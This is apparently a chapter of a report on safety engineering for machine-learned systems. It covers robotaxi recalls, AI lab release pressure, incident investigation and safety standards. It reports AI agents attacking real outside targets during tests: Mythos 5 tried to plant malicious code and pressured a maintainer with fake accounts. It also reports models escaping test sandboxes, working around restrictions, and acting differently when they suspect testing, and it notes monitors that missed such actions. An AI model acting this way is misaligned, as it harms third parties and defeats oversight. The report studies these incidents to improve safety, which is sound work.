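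The closed-lane incidents in the autumn show that the update did not eliminate the problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether it helped without knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after it. It is also unknown whether some incidents were new errors introduced by the update or a later one. Waymo could check this by replaying recordings of the autumn incidents through the software from before June.

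An earlier fix raises the same difficulty. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed in December 2025, Waymo stated that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. All the affected cars had the new software by then. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. That is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the fix failed, because almost a year had passed since the installation and most incidents could fall in that period even if they had become much rarer.

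In both the school bus and police recalls, a car stopped correctly and then moved off too early. This could be a coincidence, but an assessor who treated each recall as a separate small repair would have no reason to ask whether one part of the software caused both.

Before releasing an update, developers can run the new version in some cars without giving it control and compare its decisions with those of the current version. They can then let it control a few cars while keeping the old version ready to restore. These steps catch frequent new errors but are unlikely to reveal one that occurs once in ten million miles.

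### Release pressure at AI companies

AI developers also face commercial deadlines when they decide how much checking a new model needs. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, compared with months for earlier models. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

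The newspaper also reported that testers often examined an earlier version of a model instead of the one the public received. OpenAI described the versions as basically identical. A developer can support such a claim about the size of a change only by testing both versions.

Some companies' safety frameworks take competition into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks really have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The argument for such a clause is that one careful company achieves little by holding back while a careless one goes ahead. But the company itself decides whether the conditions are met, and it does so when a rival's release has made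 delay most damaging to its business.

Anthropic has changed its own commitments close to when they would have applied. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold the model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for lowering the requirement just before having to meet it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

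By late 2026, some of the resistance to new releases came from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

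Anyone can confirm the changes to the frameworks by comparing the published versions. The accounts of testing time and staff doubts come mostly from anonymous sources, although neither company's reply contradicts the main point. It is reasonable to infer that competition caused these decisions, and the companies largely say so themselves about the framework changes. None of this evidence shows that a shortened test or a relaxed commitment has led to a particular harm. That includes the case of OpenAI's flattering update, for which the company blamed a missing test and its own decision to overrule the testers, not a lack of time.

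The 737 MAX investigators had hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records, and nobody has comparable records from an AI company. Comparing Boeing with AI companies therefore supports the claim that they face similar incentives, but it cannot show that AI companies' staff have responded as Boeing's did.

### Signs that a change is larger than its description

Anyone who has to approve an update can look for these signs:

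- **An early promise.** The company told customers or investors how much approval or training the change would need before anyone had assessed it.
- **Two names.** Staff use one term among themselves and a more familiar one with the regulator.
- **Effort in place of effect.** The description covers lines of code, training examples or computing time, but not how behaviour changed.
- **Only an average.** The developer reports that errors fell from 2,000 to 1,500 but not how many are new, or in which scenarios.
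- **A different version.** The tests used an earlier model, or somebody changed a limit after the hazard assessment, as Boeing did with MCAS.
- **Accumulated changes.** Each update is small compared with the last one, but nobody has compared the current version with the one that the regulator approved.
- **Missing instructions.** Someone has asked to take the change out of the manual or the release notes.
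- **A moved threshold.** The company revised its own standard shortly before the product had to meet it.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A manual that described every function would be too long to use, and a standard may need revising because it was badly written. An assessor who finds one should ask for the results of running the approved and new versions on the same cases, which a developer that has tested the update properly will already have.

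## Investigating a failure that has no faulty line of code

Comparing an update with the approved version catches many problems before release, but some failures appear only in service, and investigators must then find out why. Aviation's method relies on preserved recordings, an independent investigator, a defect that engineers can reproduce, a fix for the whole fleet, and protected reporting of near-misses.

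### What survives of the aviation method

Airliners carry crash-resistant recorders for flight data and cockpit sound. Searchers recovered the recorders from Air France flight 447 from the seabed two years after the crash, and without them investigators could hardly have known what the pilots did. This practice applies fully to learned components. Their inputs and outputs are already digital, so a developer only has to decide beforehand to keep them.

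The need for independent investigators also applies to machine-learned components, because it concerns people rather than software. The NTSB neither approves nor sells vehicles, and it investigated the Uber crash in Tempe much as it would a plane crash. So far, no body with comparable legal powers routinely investigates failures of language models.

The Ariane 5 investigators traced the failure to a faulty instruction. Investigators can often reproduce a learned component's error, but they will not find such an instruction behind it. New software can still reach every car in a fleet within days, but without a faulty instruction to correct, it is harder to know what the update has fixed.

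Near-miss reporting depends on people noticing a mistake and feeling safe enough to report it. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics, and the FAA generally does not penalise unintentional violations that they report promptly. AI developers have no comparable long-standing system, but they can search stored records for near-misses that nobody reported, as airlines do with flight data.

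### Examining a learned failure

Suppose the shop's language model enters a refund of $480 for a $48 order. With no faulty line to find, an investigator has to study how the error depends on the input and the training:

1. **Replay the recorded input.** One replay is enough for a frozen pedestrian detector, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the investigator runs the email 200 times. The model enters the wrong amount in 14 runs, or 7 percent.
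2. **Vary one factor.** The email includes an old invoice for $480. Without the invoice, the model makes no errors in 200 runs. If the error rate were still 7 percent, a clean result like that would occur about once in two million attempts.
3. **Estimate how often the error recurs.** The 7 percent applies only to this email. The investigator searches past emails for others that mention several amounts and checks what the shop paid.
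4. **Look for the training cause.** Perhaps nearly every training example mentioned a single amount. The developer can test this explanation by retraining the model with more varied examples.
5. **Retest after the change.** The new version has to handle the original email, variations of it and the ordinary test cases.

If the error rate is 7 percent, ten replays have a 48 percent chance of showing no errors. An investigator who runs only ten could remove something irrelevant from the email, see no errors, and wrongly blame what was removed.

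Varying one factor at a time can also hide a cause. If the email quotes $480 in two places and either is enough to mislead the model, removing only one doesn't change the output. Testing combinations solves this, but ten factors that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

### Why fixing one case is not enough

Suppose the developer tells the model to ignore old invoices, and the model then handles the original email correctly 200 times. It might still pay the wrong amount when a customer mentions an earlier refund or a price in another currency.

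Correcting a line of conventional code improves the result for every input that reaches it, and engineers can search the program for the same mistake elsewhere. A learned component has no faulty line to identify the affected inputs, so the investigator has to guess what the failures have in common, collect new cases that share that feature, and measure the error rate on them. Some of those cases should be kept from the developers, who might otherwise train the model on them and leave similar errors in place.

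### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

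| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, where immediate braking would have avoided her |
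| −0.25 | The software commands steering and braking |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | The car stops again, after the software has detected a slipping wheel |

The software used the type of collision to decide whether the car should stay in place or pull out of traffic. It mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so it pulled the car over. The pedestrian's legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again.

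Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an investigation that looked only for a broken part would have ended there. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarised Exponent's finding as being that the car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. That fits the seconds before the first collision, but not the two seconds before the second collision. The summary therefore makes the misjudged impact look like the only technical problem.

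Cruise's own investigation followed several of the steps above. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company spent about three weeks reviewing past driving and simulating similar situations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then changed the collision detection software, recalled all 950 affected systems, and stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

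That last statement covers one case, and road experience could not have confirmed much more for a long time. If the true rate was one failure in 10 million miles and the update had done nothing, a fleet would still have had a 74 percent chance of driving 3 million miles without a recurrence. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without a recurrence to claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence.

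The update also addressed only what the car did after a collision. It did not address why the car had more than doubled its speed while a pedestrian was crossing its lane, which Koopman traces to a machine-learned prediction that she would be out of the lane in time. It also did not address why the software lost someone it had been tracking for more than half a minute. Uber's software had similarly discarded the past positions of the woman it hit in Tempe, so this type of failure is not limited to one company or to collision detection. NHTSA was already examining how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

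Koopman suggests that after hitting what may be a person, the car should wait for remote staff before it moves. Engineers can write and test this rule, and it does not depend on better perception. It would have prevented the dragging even though the software misjudged the impact, provided the remote staff looked carefully. But it would leave more cars blocking traffic, which San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for.

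### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise did not fully pass on what the recordings contained. Its remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had seen and heard the car pulling over. The company's response team in San Francisco at first rated the crash as minor, and a message clearly stating that the car had dragged the pedestrian did not reach its internal discussion until 3:45 the next morning.

Later that day, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging, although the form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise gave NHTSA the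 full video the same day.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its ten-day report too, and first described it in a report on 3 November. More than 100 people at the company knew about it by the time Cruise first met with regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted providing a false record to influence the investigation.

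Mandatory reporting therefore worked only partly. The one-day deadline got a report to the regulator quickly, but the company chose what to write. NHTSA could compare the text with the video, which is a good reason to require the recording as well as a description. The heavy penalties came after Cruise had concealed bad news. Punishing concealment doesn't conflict with protecting people who report honest mistakes, and aviation does both.

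The public still depends on the company for most of what it knows about the crash. Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places, and both firms excluded safety engineering practice from their scope. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports present the most favourable picture possible.

### Replaying an attack by Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had much better access when it investigated a failure in its own tests. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* states that it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

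In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its written reasoning, the model had described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. This suggested a simple explanation, that the model had made an honest mistake about its surroundings and would have stopped if it had known they were real.

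*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. A model on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing could reach the internet. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of added information.

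The added facts did not change Mythos 5's attack rate. Even with all 16 in the summary, it continued in all 25 runs, so the true rate in that situation was at least 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But when the researchers asked the model directly, with about four of the facts in the summary, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Missing information alone therefore does not explain the problem.

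Adding a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking greatly reduced the rate. With that section and the 16 facts, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 31 percent. A direct prohibition helps, but a failure rate in that range is far too high for it to be the only safeguard.

Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but several other models, including two from OpenAI, often did so in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. This gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

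### From one incident to a class of failures

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to estimate how widely the behaviour occurs. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. The incident was therefore not a fluke for Mythos 5, but the scenarios were all built to invite this behaviour, so they do not show how often it would occur in ordinary work.

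The researchers could not confirm that the drop from 60 to 0.3 percent reflected a successful fix. The newer Claude models more often suspected that they were being tested, and may have held back for that reason. A rate can also be low because the attack is hard to carry out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code in 500 runs, but the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was that the attack would be impractical, so the rate might rise if an attack became easier.

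The researchers suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing the task even when it reached a convenient conclusion by bad reasoning. The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence, although many human programmers use them. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing. AISI lacked the training records and experiments to test the hypothesis, so an outside investigator would need the developer's cooperation to test it.

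The results warrant caution because the researchers relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, and nobody knows how to verify that such text reflects what produced the models' actions. They also used Claude Opus 5, one of the models they tested, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. The figures would be more convincing if people checked a random sample of the classifications.

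AISI was independent of the developer, but it was involved in the incident because it had run the test with internet access switched on. Anthropic published its own analysis, and AISI is giving METR access to the transcripts for a separate review. The attack rates probably don't depend much on who counts them, so an outside reviewer is more useful for judging how far AISI's own choices contributed to the incident.

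### Whether incident reporting has carried over

In 2026, AI companies began to disclose incidents in a way that partly resembles reporting in aviation. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reporting system is meant to help companies find their own failures through others' reports, and OpenAI's report led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, and it urged other developers to make similar searches.

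*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them anyway. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

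Automatic monitoring can miss such cases because of the same reasoning that led the models to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the break-ins, because the model's reasoning presented the action as acceptable. A monitor should therefore also check facts independently of the model's account, such as whether data is going to a real internet address.

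News of lesser incidents took a long time to reach the people affected. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic told them about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay "unacceptable" in Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

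Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it limits what other developers can learn from the cases.

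The habit of disclosure has partly carried over, but most of the obligations behind it have not. Anthropic decided what counted as an incident, how serious it was and when to publish. California's SB 53 requires developers to report only serious incidents, and a false tip that the police discarded would probably not qualify. In aviation, such minor events are the most useful to collect because they reveal a weakness before it injures anyone. A developer could adopt much of that practice by setting a deadline for telling affected people and publishing near-misses in a standard format.

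### What an AI incident record must contain

A report is of little use to an investigator who cannot replay the event. For a language model, the record needs at least the following:

| Item | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The model may have changed since, even if its name has not |
| Full input, including hidden instructions and results from tools | To tell whether the model ignored a warning or never received one |
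| Context, including earlier messages, stored memory and summaries | To find errors that the model carried over from earlier steps |
| Tool access, network connections and active safeguards | To know which actions were possible and which protections were off |
| Sampling settings | To reproduce the error at its original rate |
| Every output and action, with times | To establish what happened and in what order |

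Investigators can easily overlook a model's context. In the AISI incident, the model's own summary described real people as simulated. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones in all their replays, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The attack therefore did not depend on the original wording, but the researchers could not tell whether that wording had made an attack more likely, because they never replayed the original summary.

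Sampling settings control how a model chooses among possible next words. The model gives each candidate a score z, and a setting called temperature, T, converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the refund model is choosing between "48" and "480", and the correct amount scores 3 points higher. It writes the wrong amount about once in 21 attempts at a temperature of 1, and about once in 400 at 0.5. If the model had been running at 1, an investigator who replayed the email 50 times at 0.5 would probably see no error and might conclude that the customer had misread the refund.

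For a car, the record needs the raw sensor data, the software and map versions, and messages to and from remote staff. Recording should also continue until a person has confirmed that the event is over. The first two clips that the Cruise car sent to its remote staff lasted 3 and 14 seconds, and neither showed the car dragging the pedestrian.

The developer also has to keep the old model, because a version number is useless once the weights are gone. A shop that uses a model over the internet cannot keep the model itself, so it should ask the supplier how long each version will remain available for replay. Full records also contain customers' private details or, in hacking tests, information that could help an attacker. AISI and Anthropic therefore let a few researchers at each organisation see the complete transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies.

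## Choosing between existing safety standards and new methods

A company that builds a learned component has to choose a safety standard long before anything fails. Most available standards assume conventional software. Engineers disagree about whether to apply these standards as they stand, add to them, or rethink what safety means.

### The case for existing engineering

In slides on its plans for AI, the FAA (2024) says one of its guiding principles is to use as much existing regulation as possible. It treats AI that has finished learning as a deterministic algorithm and distinguishes it from AI that keeps learning in operation.

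Many engineers in the industry favor keeping existing safety standards. Autonomy Global reports that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, which built a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, told a 2025 panel that he saw no need to reinvent assurance. On the same panel, Jean-Guillaume Durand said that only three functions in Joby Aviation's self-flying system use machine learning: navigation without satellite signals, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Conventional methods handle everything else. A company that uses machine learning this sparingly can apply existing standards to most of its product.

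The best argument for this position comes from Leveson's work on the safety of whole systems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied her method, STPA, to a learned system for monitoring prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has criticised AI developers for using safety engineering terms without keeping their meaning. Her criticism suggests that developers should try the established methods properly before declaring them inadequate.

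The FAA's principle on using existing methods makes an exception where they prove inadequate, according to JDA Solutions' *FAA’s ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*. Existing engineering covers most of an aircraft, but the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that existing assurance practices do not cover learning from data. Durand also said that proving training data fully represent the operating domain is hard, though manageable. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne systems that use machine learning with confidence.

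### Where the 40 percent figure comes from

People who doubt the old standards often cite a finding that about 40 percent of ISO 26262's software methods do not apply to machine learning. The figure comes from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), which assessed the 34 techniques for individual units of software among the 75 software techniques in the standard's 2011 edition. The paper sorted the 34 into those that work unchanged for a learned component, those that work if adapted, and those that do not apply. Roughly 14 did not apply, including a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes.

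*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) repeats the figure as a share of all "software safety methods", but it applies to only 34 of the standard's 75 techniques. The other 41 concern the architecture, meaning how the units fit together, which Salay and colleagues assumed people would still program. If all 41 still apply, only about 14 of the 75 techniques do not, which is less than a fifth.

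The count also treats every technique as equally important. Losing a rule about variable names does no harm, because a network's weights have no names. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together, is classed as adaptable, but adapting it to a large neural network would require making the network readable first. Some of the 14 would not suit conventional software in certain programming languages either, because the standard is better suited to languages like C. Most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged belong to the lower risk levels, where they matter least.

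The figure is therefore a poor measure of how well ISO 26262 protects people from a learned component. Salay and colleagues more usefully recommend that the standard state each technique's purpose. For example, the rule about variable names helps reviewers understand the code, so the standard could require any accepted way of making a component easier to understand.

### Adding to the standards

ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctions, but a pedestrian detector can miss someone in the dark without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and from the limits of sensors and algorithms that are working as intended. When ISO 21448 was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki pointed out that it addressed these limits through hazard analysis and vehicle tests but set no requirements for developing the software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024,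 addresses much of that gap for AI in road vehicles, with guidance on safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in service.

AMLAS, a process from the University of York, serves a similar purpose in any industry. It starts by defining the component's safety requirements and its role in the system, then covers data, training, verification and deployment. Mohseni and colleagues explain that the early stages link the system's hazards to requirements for the component.

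*Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) shows how such additions can fit around existing practice. It divides the work into three layers: safety engineers identify hazards and turn them into requirements, machine-learning specialists train a model to meet those requirements, and software engineers check the code for ordinary programming errors. The evidence from training and code checks then goes into the safety case.

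McDermid and Jia's example is a program that learned from hospital records to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It chooses doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The first version recommended such a change for 35 percent of patients, while the clinicians in the records had made one for 2.6 percent. The program based each choice on the patient's current state, which did not include how the new dose differed from the last one. McDermid and Jia added that difference to the inputs and, during training, penalised changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The share of patients for whom the program recommended a sudden change fell to 7.87 percent.

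Checking the code would never have revealed this hazard, and a machine-learning specialist without clinical knowledge would have had no reason to penalise it. The example shows how to turn a known hazard into a training requirement, but not that the program is safe enough to use. The new rate is still three times the clinicians', and the comparison used past records, so no patient received the recommended doses.

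ISO 26262 and similar standards require stricter methods as the risk rises. McDermid and Jia also doubt that this central feature will survive, because it isn't obvious how to rank machine-learning methods by how much risk they remove. A supplement can require developers to look for gaps in their data, but it can't yet specify how much more checking automatic steering needs than a parking aid.

### Changing what counts as safe

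Koopman (2025), in *What’s Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, objects to the usual definition of safety. Engineers typically combine the probability p of each harm with its severity s and try to keep the total low:

p₁s₁ + … + pₙsₙ

Koopman would accept a system only if it met every safety constraint. One constraint could be that no group faces more danger than before. An update that cut a fleet's yearly injuries to people on foot from 10 to 4 but raised injuries to wheelchair users from 1 to 3 would violate that constraint, even though total injuries would fall from 11 to 7. Other constraints might forbid negligent driving, blocking a fire engine, or any pattern of behaviour that would justify a recall.

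He argues that the old definitions relied on a human driver to deal with surprises, keep the vehicle within its limits and decide when breaking a traffic rule was reasonable. Without a driver, developers have to specify all of this. That is a good reason to write broader requirements for driverless cars, but it would apply equally if people had written all the software. Constraints can also conflict. A car that must never block traffic and must always stop when unsure will sometimes have to break one of those rules, and a list of absolute limits doesn't determine which one.

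Koopman's evidence that driverless cars shift risk onto vulnerable people is weak. He notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents San Francisco's fire department recorded, or 15 percent, happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district. But he doesn't say how much of the cars' driving took place there, so we can't tell whether that share is high.

Dietterich (2025) argues in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that the existing process can manage known hazards if developers have better tools. One such tool makes rare failures more common in a simulator, then weights each failure to correct for this. If a situation has probability P in normal operation and Q in the simulator, each failure in that situation has a weight of P/Q, so a failure in a situation that the simulator produces 100 times too often counts as one hundredth of a failure. In a runway-detection example,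 57.2 percent of samples from a search aimed at failures were failures, compared with 0.6 percent from ordinary random sampling. Testers therefore learn far more from each run, but they cannot assign probabilities to situations that nobody has imagined.

For hazards of that kind, Dietterich wants developers to treat design as permanently unfinished, watching for anomalies and near misses and keeping their design tools and process ready for changes. Current definitions of a near miss may be too narrow. If a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, the car may register no problem because it kept the required two metres. A better system would work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich proposes this as a thesis topic, so developers cannot rely on it yet.

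The National Academies put more of the burden of adapting on machine learning than on the standards. Their committee found that aligning learned components with safety engineering would require changes in research, training and engineering practice, and less attention to algorithms in isolation. Gaulin writes in *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards* that the field's reliability is still below what safety-critical work requires. Dietterich and the FAA would probably handle a well-understood hazard in much the same way. Their main disagreement is about hazards that nobody foresaw, where following a standard before release helps least.

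### Trusting the learned part as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the learned component as little as possible and concentrating assurance on simpler guards around it. This would let engineers use conventional assurance even if it never works on a neural network. Engineers have long treated off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in a similar way, and the Simplex arrangement is one version of the idea.

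Testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, so strong confidence in a system's safety has to come from parts that engineers fully understand. If a small guard that they fully understand blocks every dangerous action, the system's safety no longer depends on the neural network.

A guard works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area, because the guard needs only a conventional navigation system and the ability to take over the controls. A car is harder to guard because crashes happen in many ways. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million crashes. Emergency braking protects against only some collisions, and frequent hard braking is itself a hazard.

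Bloomfield and Rushby propose borrowing an idea from nuclear power stations, which have a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. It keeps the reactor within safe limits so that operators rarely need a shutdown. In a car, a second perception system could do the same without having to be highly reliable. Suppose the main system recognizes a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The second system detects an unidentified obstruction and changes lanes, so the emergency brakes aren't needed. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several emergency guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with braking in dense traffic and cameras with speed control on highways. These are design proposals, without measurements of how often the guards would intervene or what they would miss.

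### When no simple guard exists

A guard needs a definition of a dangerous action and a way to detect one. For a general-purpose language model, it may have neither. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model that rewrites a text, which may help someone writing in a second language or help a student plagiarise. The request and the answer can be identical in both cases, so a guard that checks only those cannot tell the cases apart. Rules trained into the model itself are even weaker protection, because they can also fail when the model misinterprets the situation.

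Bloomfield and Rushby's low opinion of what language models can do dates from June 2025 and is now outdated. Their argument about guards does not depend on it. A more capable model can do more things, so a guard has more to recognise.

They also doubt that fixing faults as they appear will remove the serious ones, and illustrate this with an example from Koopman:

| | Fewer, more frequent faults | Many rare faults |
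|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| Failures from each fault | 1 in 100 million uses | 1 in 100 billion uses |
| Failures from all faults | 1 in a million uses | 1 in a million uses |
| Faults seen after a billion uses | Nearly all | About 1% |

Two systems can fail equally often at first even though one has 100 faults and the other has far more, each triggered much more rarely. If developers fix every fault that appears in the first billion uses, the first system will hardly ever fail, but the second will still fail about 99 percent as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect general-purpose models to resemble the second system. That seems plausible for software that accepts almost any input, but they do not measure it.

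Some outputs of a general-purpose model are still easy to check with a conventional program. If the model writes a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, the program can confirm every step, regardless of how the model found the proof. It can also check a timetable or a plan against clear rules. Someone has to make sure, however, that the model proved the right statement or followed the right rules.

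### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models have no simple guard for most of what their models can do, and several have turned to safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. In one common type, the developer uses test results to argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance through hacking.

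Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, contend that work on AI safety cases leaves out much of what makes safety cases useful in other industries. Engineers in those industries start the case when development begins, record each hazard and how they removed or reduced it, and update the case until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and rest on tests that found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step.

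Feakins and colleagues found a published outline that used test evidence as direct support for the claim that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Another framework considered only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, so developers could leave out an early, milder form of the same fault. Papers on AI safety cases justify the method by its use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails unless AI developers also adopt the methods used in those fields.

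Others object to safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks they have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had a single convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development and that evaluation continues after release. This describes good practice, but some cases merely justify a decision, a problem older than AI that safety engineers call "paper safety". A company that writes its case after choosing a release date will be tempted to justify that date, however well it structures the argument.

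The AI researchers have a partial defence. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers, said that their framework could also cover decisions about training. Hilton and colleagues briefly discuss steps during development and list many problems as open. A stronger defence is that aviation's development practices have a long safety record behind them and no way of training AI does, so tests of the finished model remain the most direct evidence available.

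The remedy Feakins and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. They outline how a developer might reduce the risk of a model helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The developer cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. They also mention the tests in which this technique reduced covert actions, although the models in those tests behaved better when they suspected they were being tested. Setting out the argument step by step would at least give a reviewer a place to raise this objection.

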